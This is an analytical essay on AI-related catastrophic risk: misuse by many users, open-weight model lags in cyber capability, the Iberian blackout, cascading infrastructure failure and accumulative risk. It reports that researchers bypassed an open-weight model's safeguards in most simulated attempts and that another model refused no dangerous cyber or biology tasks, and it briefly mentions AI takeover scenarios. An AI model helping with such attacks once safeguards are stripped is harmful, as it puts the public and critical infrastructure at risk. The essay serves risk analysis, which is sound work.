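This result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. Researchers can roughly estimate how many people have access to a model, but nobody has measured the chance that a given person will try to cause a disaster and succeed before anyone intervenes. The yearly chance of a disaster falls to about 0.01% if the figure is one in a billion and rises to 63% if it is one in 100,000.

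The figure is also an average, so the risk could be spread evenly or come from a few people. Ten determined people with a 1% chance each would produce almost the same yearly risk, even if the other 99,990 were harmless. In that case, giving another 100,000 people access would add no risk unless some of them were equally determined.

The ten-year figure also assumes that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Perhaps there is only a 10% chance that the available tools make the disaster possible at all, but if they do, each person's yearly chance of causing it is one in 100,000. The average chance per person is still one in a million a year, but the chance of a disaster is now about 6% in the first year and only 10% over ten years, because there is a 90% chance that nobody could succeed with these tools. Several years without a disaster would therefore be reassuring about those tools,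 but not about better ones released later.

Even if the police stopped nine out of ten disasters, the yearly chance of one would fall only to about 1%, which adds up to a 63% chance over a century. This is why, on Bostrom's account, adequate policing would have to make such acts "virtually impossible".

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the risk is existential. If one disaster in a thousand were permanent, a 9.5% yearly chance of disaster would mean about a 0.01% yearly chance of existential catastrophe. The argument then depends on how sure anyone can be that people would recover from the other 999 disasters.

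### The defenders' head start

Access to a capability can spread suddenly when a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban abusers and withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that an open release gives up those options permanently. The release is therefore irreversible, although it does not by itself determine humanity's future.

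New abilities have usually appeared in closed models first. This gives defenders with access some time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, a level the best closed models had passed in April before reaching 171. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag in general ability. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days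 behind.

Part of the difference is timing, because an open-weight model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so its lag had been growing for around two months when Epoch reported it, whereas Kimi's weights had been public for 29 days. On their release days, GLM-5.3 would have been roughly four to five months behind in cybersecurity, and Kimi was 64 days behind in general ability.

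That still leaves a gap, and hacking ability does not always keep pace with general ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, deliberately reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests, so open-weight developers had further to catch up. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models lagged in general ability by an average of only four months between January and May 2026. It used its own broader index for that figure, so the different tests may also partly explain why the gap in hacking looks larger.

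It is less clear whether the lag in cybersecurity is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for models tested by the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores behind it rest on only a few tests.

These figures only approximate the time that defenders get. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they share those models with defenders, defenders get more time. Many potential misusers can't run the largest models at home, though they can rent computers that can. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

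Defenders have used the time before open-weight models catch up to look for vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

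Attackers can learn where a security flaw is from its published fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use their head start to find thousands of flaws must therefore also deliver the fixes quickly, or the fixes may help attackers find targets.

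### Patching under pressure

The PHP flaws of October 2026 tested whether defenders could do this. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several of the underlying bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working attacks that could have hit more than two thirds of the web. Other software also has old bugs that its developers judged harmless, and AI may make some of them dangerous too.

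PHP's developers fixed four versions of the language at once. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Defenders have to find every neglected website, because an attacker needs only one. Even so, Whittaker judged that defenders had "largely averted" a wave of mass hacks.

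The defenders had some luck, because Calif's team reported what it had found to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and a hostile team would have kept quiet. But somebody was already attempting attacks four days before the fix, and the known damage was still small. The attackers may have had limited aims, as the sceptic would expect, or may have run out of time.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". He reconsidered this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after the PHP emergency and other serious flaws that month. He still largely agrees with his argument, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" understates the turbulence for people who weren't expecting any. So far the evidence supports his view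 more than predictions of outright disaster, but GLM-5.3 had been public for less than three months when he wrote.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives reasons to expect defenders to keep up with attackers. There are more defenders, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe adds that AI has been able to help with scams for several years without transforming how attackers work. But defenders have these advantages as a group, and a small hospital with an old server may have none of them.

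Defenders can also rule out some kinds of flaw before anyone looks for them, by proving mathematically that a program doesn't contain them. A computer can check every step of such a proof, and the proof can cover every input up to a stated size, rather than just the sample that an ordinary test tries. Writing these proofs has traditionally been slow. Proving the core of one operating system, seL4, correct took about 20 person-years. AI could make this practical for much more software by writing the proofs.

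A proof that software lacks a particular kind of flaw is especially useful against mass misuse, because thousands of attackers searching for that flaw will all fail. But the proof covers only the properties that somebody chose to prove. It doesn't stop a programmer from using sound code badly, or an employee from giving away a password.

### Harms that stop and harms that spread

Most misuse needs continuing effort. A fraudster has to find another victim tomorrow, and an intruder who is locked out of a network has to break in again. If the police arrest half of the fraudsters and the rest carry on, fraud roughly halves. The damage may last, since stolen secrets can't be taken back, but it doesn't keep growing by itself. Enough simultaneous attacks could still overwhelm the people who respond to them, and an attack on a power station could start a chain of other failures.

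Harms that spread by themselves are different because one success can be enough. The arithmetic of 100,000 people is most worrying for these harms, since arresting the person responsible doesn't stop the spread. Computer worms spread this way, but as the Slammer worm illustrated, they need connected machines, and people can disconnect a machine, wipe it and start again.

Engineered disease is the hardest case for the sceptic. People can't be switched off like computers while doctors look for a cure, and they can't avoid one another completely for long. The disease needs no further help from whoever released it, even if that person acted alone or has since died. It also strains the premises of the sceptical argument. It directly damages repair capacity by making doctors, nurses and power-station workers ill. People might notice it only after it had spread widely, and a vaccine takes far longer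 to make and distribute than a software update.

Humanity's survival of past pandemics is only partly reassuring, because those pandemics arose naturally. Nielsen argues that dangerous new weapons seldom arise by chance and instead come from people who understand a subject well enough to direct the search for them.

It is uncertain how much AI adds to this danger. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, says several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also says it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. A model's answers in a test therefore don't show how many people could complete the work. If those obstacles remain strong, the number of people in the calculation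 might be a few hundred instead of 100,000.

Safeguards matter less once a model is open-weight. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The model refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks in either field. The official measurements are narrower. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly behind the best closed American models. AISI cautions that its cybersecurity results do not show how models perform in other areas, so the lag in biology may be different.

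A head start of a few months would also help less in biology than in software. Engineers can use that time to fix particular software flaws and copy each fix to millions of machines. Health services can't do the same for a disease that does not exist yet. They can prepare for many diseases at once, with better monitoring, cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective equipment, but most of that takes years.

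### Global or existential?

An engineered pandemic could easily be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it killed everyone or left survivors who could never rebuild. Although RAND's researchers could not rule out extinction by disease, a pandemic that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. A disease also runs short of new hosts as people die or keep apart, much as the Slammer worm ran out of machines to infect. It doesn't search for the communities it has missed, whereas a hostile AI might.

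Several misusers could do more damage than one, even without coordinating. If independent people caused such disasters at an average rate of one every ten years, a second would follow within two years of the first about 18% of the time, while hospitals and governments were still weak. The figure might be lower because a pandemic would also disrupt the laboratories, power supplies and computers that the next attacker needed, or higher if the first attack inspired imitators.

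Mass misuse therefore challenges the sceptic more on whether a global catastrophe will happen than on whether it would be permanent. A lone attacker with a self-spreading weapon might start a catastrophe that nobody could stop in time. For it to be existential, the survivors would also have to fail to rebuild in every later generation, and an attacker who dies in the first year could not ensure that.

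## Could an infrastructure collapse spread too far to repair?

Damage to infrastructure might keep survivors from rebuilding if it takes out the services they need for repairs, even though a lone attacker can't stop them. Nearly all of those services run on electricity. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, describe a "global catastrophic infrastructure loss", in which infrastructure and industry stop working across a continent or the whole world. They think it would most likely begin with a long blackout.

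### From electricity to food

Batteries or generators keep many services running for a while after the power fails. Practical Engineering (2022), an engineer's account of a total grid collapse, warns that mobile phones and the internet might not last long. The other services then fail at different speeds, and people need most of them to restore the rest.

| Service | Why it fails without electricity | Why repairs need it |
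|---|---|---|
| Communications | Phone masts and exchanges run down their batteries, then their fuel | Engineers in different places must coordinate each step of a restart |
| Payments | Card terminals and banks need power and a connection | Companies have to buy fuel, parts and labour |
| Water | Pumps and treatment works stop | Some power stations need it for cooling, and workers need to drink |
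| Fuel | Refineries, pipelines and filling stations use electric pumps | Backup generators and repair vehicles burn it |
| Food | Cold stores warm up and deliveries stop | Workers have to eat |

Repair crews could probably do without payments for some time, since a government can promise to settle the bills later. Fuel is harder to replace. Generators keep phones, water pumps and control rooms working only while the diesel lasts. Depots need electricity to pump out more diesel, so crews become less able to make repairs as the damage grows.

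People can work around some of these dependencies with backup equipment or manual labor. German farmers interviewed for *Resilience in Agriculture* said the law requires cattle and pig farms to keep an emergency generator with enough fuel to run it. Dairy farms with milking robots would have to switch to manual operation. They might get less milk, but their cows would not fall ill from going unmilked.

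### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that about 55 million people lost electricity. The official investigators documented in unusual detail how a cascade can spread faster than people can control it, though they did not list AI among the causes.

In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began swinging back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting ten power lines and sending less electricity to France, but both steps lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Some solar and wind plants in Spain then began to disconnect, as power plants do automatically when the voltage gets too high.

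Those plants had been helping to keep the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused more plants to disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. The rest of the grid went down within seconds.

Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence that cuts off some customers when there is too little electricity. It worked as designed, but the problem was high voltage rather than a shortage. Cutting off customers raised the voltage further, although Bialek notes that the grid would have collapsed anyway.

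Spain also had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. Only about 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected a minute before the collapse, and operators had to switch on the rest by hand, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's president told Euronews (2026) that the blackout had no single cause and was "a perfect storm of multiple factors".

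Portugal had no voltage problems until the collapse spread from Spain. Unlike Spain, it already required its larger wind and solar plants to help control voltage. But the cascade stopped at the Pyrenees because the lines to France disconnected automatically. A small area of France lost power briefly, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

This blackout may have been foreseeable. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind, but Power Magazine reports that the investigators found its root causes remarkably similar to those of an incident in south-east Europe the year before. Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, six months after the blackout.

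### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers therefore begin with a "black start". They start a plant that needs no outside supply, such as a hydroelectric station with its own small generator, and use it to power a nearby line and another station. They then connect a few customers at a time, because supply and demand must stay closely matched. This creates a small working "island". Engineers expand several islands, synchronise them and join them.

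A grid is much easier to restart when a neighbour still has power. Spain built power islands of its own and also drew electricity from France and Morocco. Several of the islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to restore power there from neighbouring areas. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

The dependencies in the table caused problems even in this fairly quick recovery. Power Magazine reports that voice communications failed at some power plants and local distribution companies, though the national operators' own systems kept working. Some black-start plants, which should be able to start alone, had difficulty doing so. Solar panels that engineers could neither monitor nor control made the islands unstable. The investigators recommended realistic tests of black-start plants every three years,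 and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public phone networks. Twenty-four hours would have covered the Iberian blackout but not one that lasted a week.

If early attempts to restore power fail for several days, batteries run flat and generators run out of fuel at the sites engineers need to control. Engineers would then have to bring power to each site before they could use that site to restore power elsewhere.

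Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, describes a similar deadlock on the internet, in which two pieces of networking software each need the other in order to start. Engineers could get round this by installing an older version, but they may need a working network to send it. Manheim accepts that they could send it by post instead, as long as the postal service did not depend on the same network. A deadlock like this usually lasts only until somebody finds a slower way round it.

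Destroyed equipment causes much longer delays. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that large transformers, which change the voltage between parts of a grid, are often made to order and take 12 to 24 months to produce. Damage to a single undersea cable, Estlink 2, left a link between Finland and Estonia out of service for more than seven months, according to Risk & Insurance's *Four Converging Threats Are Making Critical Infrastructure Increasingly Fragile*.

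Operators can often route power around a few broken transformers. But if a disaster destroyed 300 of them and the surviving factories could supply 100 a year, replacing them all would take at least three years. The factories would also need electricity, so recovery would depend heavily on whether some of them were outside the blackout.

In Spain, the automatic disconnections that spread the blackout also protected power plants from damaging voltages. That helps explain why engineers could restart most of the plants the same day.

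### When two networks depend on each other

A electricity grid and a communications network that are each sturdy alone can be fragile when they depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues showed this with a simple model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in Nature in 2010). Each network consists of points joined at random by links. Every point in the power network depends on one point in the communications network, and vice versa. A point fails if its partner fails, or if it gets cut off from the main body of its own network.

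Suppose each point has four links on average, and an accident removes 40% of the points in the power network. Their partners in the communications network fail too. Some of the remaining power stations are now cut off from the main grid, so they also fail, leaving about 53% working. Their partners then fail and cut off others in the communications network, leaving about 43% of that network working. That damages the power network again, leaving about 39% of it working. The rounds of failure get smaller for a while, but they continue until nothing works.

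If $k$ is the average number of links per point, the share of points that must survive the initial accident for a large working network to remain is

$$p_{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dependent}} \approx \frac{2.4554}{k}$$

With an average of four links per point, a single network can lose almost three quarters of its points before it falls apart, but two networks that depend on each other can lose only about 39%.

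The dependent pair also collapses with less warning. A single network's working part shrinks smoothly to zero as damage approaches the network's threshold. At the pair's threshold, about 31% of each network still works, but slightly more damage leaves none of it working. The same initial damage to a single network would leave about 54% of its points working.

Hubs, which are points with very many links, normally hold a network together after random damage. But if a hub depends on a poorly connected point in another network, it can fail as easily as that point does.

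These thresholds are not estimates for real grids, which differ from the model in several ways:

- **Backup.** A phone mast with a charged battery does not fail the moment its power supply does, and a grid operator may have its own private phone lines. Real dependence is rarely one-to-one.
- **Islands.** The model treats every piece that gets cut off from the main network as dead, whereas a black start relies on small pieces working alone. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) studies a version in which some of these pieces survive.
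- **Physics.** The model contains no voltage. Spain's grid collapsed because of how electricity behaves on the lines, even though very few of the lines had failed.
- **Repair.** Nobody in the model fixes anything.

Backup, islands and repair make real systems sturdier than the model, while voltage problems can make them weaker.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that real systems are becoming more fragile, a question Buldyrev and colleagues' model doesn't address. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Useful technologies could make society fragile simply by accumulating, as each comes to depend on others. Unlike Bostrom's vulnerable world, this doesn't require a uniquely dangerous invention or anyone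 who wants to use it.

Manheim compares a farm of the past, which needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern farm that needs satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If a system needs every one of its $N$ parts, and part $i$ fails independently with probability $F_i$, the chance that the system fails is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - F_i)$$

If ten parts each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. With a hundred such parts, it is about 63%.

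The formula assumes that no part has a substitute. If each of the ten parts had an independent backup that also failed 1% of the time, the system would fail only about 0.1% of the time. Backups help less if they share a weakness with the original. Manheim gives the example of car makers who had tried to protect their supply of metallic paint but discovered after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all their suppliers bought pigment from one factory.

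The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says that it fails if any one of them is false:

- In at least one critical system, such as farming or communications, new technology keeps adding efficiency at the expense of resilience.
- Economic growth doesn't make resources so abundant that resilience becomes cheap.
- Fragility stays hard to spot, so some failures continue to take people by surprise.

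AI might undermine the third assumption by helping engineers find weaknesses, as it has already helped them find flaws in software.

Manheim adds that fragility can cause a collapse only if people can't return to simpler systems, and if failures either set off others or share a cause. Less obviously, failures must also be rare. Companies fix the small problems they notice, so their systems may go for years without a serious failure. Meanwhile they build new layers on top, scrap the old equipment and lose the workers who knew how to use it. By the time something serious goes wrong, they may be four or five steps past the last point where they could have gone back. The lessons from small failures may therefore allow a larger one to build up, which is a good reply to sceptics who expect small failures to make large ones less likely.

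Manheim concedes that modern computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to survive failures. These networks are among the most complex things people have built, so complexity need not bring fragility if somebody pays for resilience. Manheim replies that such designs protect against the faults that engineers expected. Spain's defences against a shortage of electricity are a good example. Manheim also argues that companies will tend to spend too little on resilience, because a company can lose only what it owns, while a wider collapse hurts everybody.

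The hypothesis is hard to test because it has no date by which the collapse should happen. It is also more about whether a collapse will happen than whether it would be permanent. In the 2018 draft, Manheim thought at least one self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-total collapse of food supplies, but worried that hungry neighbours would find such groups and fight over what they had.

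### Where AI could reach many grids

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) notes that engineers have used AI in energy systems for decades. Systems that generate text, like those behind chatbots, are newer to control rooms. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes AI that improves forecasts and gives human operators recommendations at critical moments. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, was still experimenting with AI in late 2024 and said its potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (PJM, 2024).

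In these accounts, AI mostly gives advice, which a person can reject. That may be changing, since the December 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper found that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of American infrastructure.

AI could affect several grids at once through a shared forecasting error. According to Kroposki's figures, Texans needed 69 gigawatts during a record cold spell in February 2021, more than the 67 expected for even an extreme winter peak. An AI trained on past winters could fail to predict such a peak, and neighbouring grids that used the same AI could all underestimate demand on the same day. They would then have less power to lend one another. But operators would see demand rising above the forecast, and they could cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

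Bad advice could be harder to recognise. Before the Iberian blackout, Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to calm the swings. It worked, but it also raised the voltage. An AI assistant that had learned from the same procedures would probably have recommended the same steps. But such advice could bring down many grids at once only if they were all in a similarly delicate state.

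Failures of software in the equipment itself could spread further. Solar panels, batteries and most wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, whose behaviour depends on their programming. Bialek warns that engineers understand single inverters well but not how thousands of them behave together. Investigators traced one of the swings before the Iberian blackout to the controls of a single renewable plant. Data from two inverter manufacturers also showed rooftop solar systems disconnecting as the voltage rose.

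If a large manufacturer sent out a faulty update, whether or not AI had written it, inverters in several countries could malfunction on the same day. Disconnecting cross-border power lines contained the Iberian blackout, but it would not stop a fault that arrived over the internet. The failure would resemble the CrowdStrike outage, but it would affect power plants instead of office computers. Its extent would depend on how much of each grid's power came through that manufacturer's inverters. Engineers might be able to restart the grid with other plants.

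A shared AI fault could therefore plausibly black out several grids, but it would be much less likely to wreck them. Protective devices disconnect equipment when the voltage or current becomes dangerous, whatever the control room has ordered. A fault would disable those devices only by chance, whereas an attacker would have reason to disable them first. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* warns that AI may make powerful cyberattacks on infrastructure easier. Protective devices can also have the wrong settings, as many in Spain did, and some of those disconnected plants too early. The opposite error would leave equipment exposed to dangerous voltages or currents.

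### If the power stayed off

Engineers can restore a lost service in hours or days, and factories can replace destroyed equipment in months or years, but deaths are permanent. A blackout that destroys no equipment can still kill huge numbers of people if it lasts long enough, so the length of an outage matters more than its initial extent.

The most alarming estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, is that a prolonged collapse of the national grid could kill up to 90% of Americans through starvation, disease and the breakdown of society. Nobody has published a model that explains the figure, so it is poor evidence of how many would die, though it shows how seriously some people take the danger. The chairman of the congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy from high-altitude nuclear explosions that can damage electronics) raised similar concerns but gave no estimate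 of deaths.

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled the question more carefully in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*. Their model links the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and they checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack severely damaged the American grid and recovery took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if they shared food fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse struck most of the country and recovery took a year, there could be famine. Venezuela's blackouts were far shorter, so they are a weak test of the year-long forecast.

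A worldwide loss of industry would reduce harvests as well as deliveries. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how such a loss would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% lower than now.

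These estimates may be too low. The researchers had too little data to include improved crop varieties, and say that leaving them out probably makes the losses look smaller. Their model is also based on yield differences between places that farm with and without modern inputs. Farmers who have always ploughed with oxen already have the animals, which a farmer whose tractor has just run out of fuel probably lacks.

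If harvests fell by 40%, fewer than 40% of people might starve, because farmers feed much of the world's maize and soybeans to animals, and people could eat those crops instead. The losses would also be uneven. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75% of their yields, while most African countries would lose less. Jehn and colleagues found no place that is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia came closest, but it would still need trade and help from other countries.

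Several of these researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed everyone after a catastrophe. Another ALLFED study, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), concluded that nearly everyone could still have water, shelter, basic medicine and transport in the short and medium term. The study considered what would be physically possible, and people might achieve less without preparation.

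These studies suggest that an outage of a year or more could be a global catastrophe, but they give no reason to think it would kill everyone. They also suggest that the number of deaths would depend heavily on cooperation. Governments would have to ration fuel, persuade farmers to share their grain, and move it to regions without it, all while the phones were down. If they could not do that, people could starve even where the harvest was large enough to feed them.

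## Could AI wear down the institutions that would have to respond?

Sharing food fairly through a long blackout would take working governments and public trust in them. AI might weaken both years before the blackout. A blackout no worse than ones people have already survived could then do far more harm, because society would be less able to cope.

The possibility that AI could wear down institutions is central to the accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI systems each do limited damage to the economy, politics or military stability, and the damage in one area makes the others more fragile. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. She contrasts it with the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good. Ord has this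 kind of event in mind when he writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life and several problems have been growing for years. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Surveillance is so pervasive that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

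The collapse then comes in steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of fabricated news have left people too divided to restore order.
4. Minor faults in AI systems get worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications.
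5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an "orchestrated" attack triggers the collapse, so the story still depends on an adversary. Her hypothesis doesn't strictly need one, since it requires only a "triggering event", which could be a solar storm or a faulty update. But the story is much less convincing if the trigger is an accident. A fault would be unlikely to hit three continents on the same night or to wreck the grids, so engineers could probably restart them fairly quickly. Years of accumulated weakness would then have to turn a day or two without power into riots and wars.

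In Kasirzadeh's scenario, however, the attackers do nothing after the first step, and nobody stops engineers from restarting the grids. Distrust, disorder and governments' preoccupation with their own problems delay the recovery. Kasirzadeh therefore gives a reason why a recovery might stall without anyone opposing it, at least until the wars begin and bring human adversaries.

The scenario is weakest at the end, where Kasirzadeh says that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, but doesn't identify what would stop later generations from rebuilding. She does argue that past collapses are a poor guide to a world this interconnected.

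### Measuring lost resilience

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions add up, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because a model that includes the connections between economies, governments and infrastructure is more realistic than a story about a single rogue AI and can be used to decide what to monitor. She proposes that oversight bodies in each sector share data and watch for critical thresholds, and that researchers test the hypothesis with simulations.

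This answer is incomplete, because a realistic model can still be impossible to test. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and which warning signs would show that a society was approaching one. Until someone specifies what level of distrust or unemployment is dangerous, almost any bad news could count as evidence for the hypothesis.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh treats financial crises as the standard example of accumulated risk. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortages didn't cause failures that might have led to stricter rules. The system looked sound until reserves were so low that a shock could bring down many banks together. Central banks now run stress tests to calculate whether each bank could meet its obligations after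 a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks similar tests could measure how vulnerable societies are to AI, but says researchers still have to develop them.

She also explains why regulators might let the risk build up. A regulator who assesses AI products one at a time may reasonably approve each of them, since each brings real benefits and adds very little risk. Only the combined risk of all the products is large enough to justify caution, and nothing requires the regulator to assess them together.

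### How one harm could worsen another

Bales breaks a related argument into separate claims, which makes it easier to see where someone might disagree. He first claims that AI will cause several distinct harms. People could misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation or weapons. It could also cause harm without malice, through accidents, unemployment and a growing concentration of wealth and power.

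His second claim is that these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately. Suppose that an epidemic would kill 1,000 people in a country that trusted its doctors, and that false rumours about vaccines would kill nobody in a year without an epidemic. If the two coincide and 3,000 people die, the interaction is responsible for 2,000 of the deaths. (Bales also claims that the combined harm could be existential, through concentrated power, loss of control or an AI takeover.)

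He is most concerned about interactions that reduce a society's general ability to deal with problems, because they would make every other harm worse. He describes four of them.

One way AI could wear down institutions is by weakening the social contract. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, more people will try to join the elite, partly to avoid falling behind. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite with support from a resentful public, and the resulting instability weakens the state. Bales draws here on historical work by Turchin and by Acemoglu and Johnson.

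Institutions could also become exhausted. Officials dealing with an AI-assisted cyberattack are unavailable for other work. Britain's health services had little spare capacity at the peaks of the Covid pandemic. People who live through one disaster after another can also become defeatist.

Wealthy people could protect themselves from much of the harm. Someone who can afford a private hospital, for example, suffers less when an accident closes the public one. The people with the most power to act might therefore be the least aware of the problem and have the least reason to solve it.

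Finally, disinformation could leave people believing falsehoods and distrusting accurate sources. They would then struggle to agree on what had gone wrong, let alone what to do about it.

Bales acknowledges that none of this is certain. New kinds of work may replace the jobs that AI takes, and as of early 2025, when he wrote, disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results. Harms can also offset each other. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other accidents.

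Bales sets aside AI's possible benefits, such as making governments more capable or helping defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. He does this to understand the worst outcomes, much as NASA engineers study how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show whether AI will weaken institutions on balance. A government that used AI to process claims faster or find false rumours sooner might be better prepared for a crisis than it is today.

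### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

Researchers have measured one kind of lost capacity fairly directly, the skill of people who work with AI. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who used it regularly performed without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the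 three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

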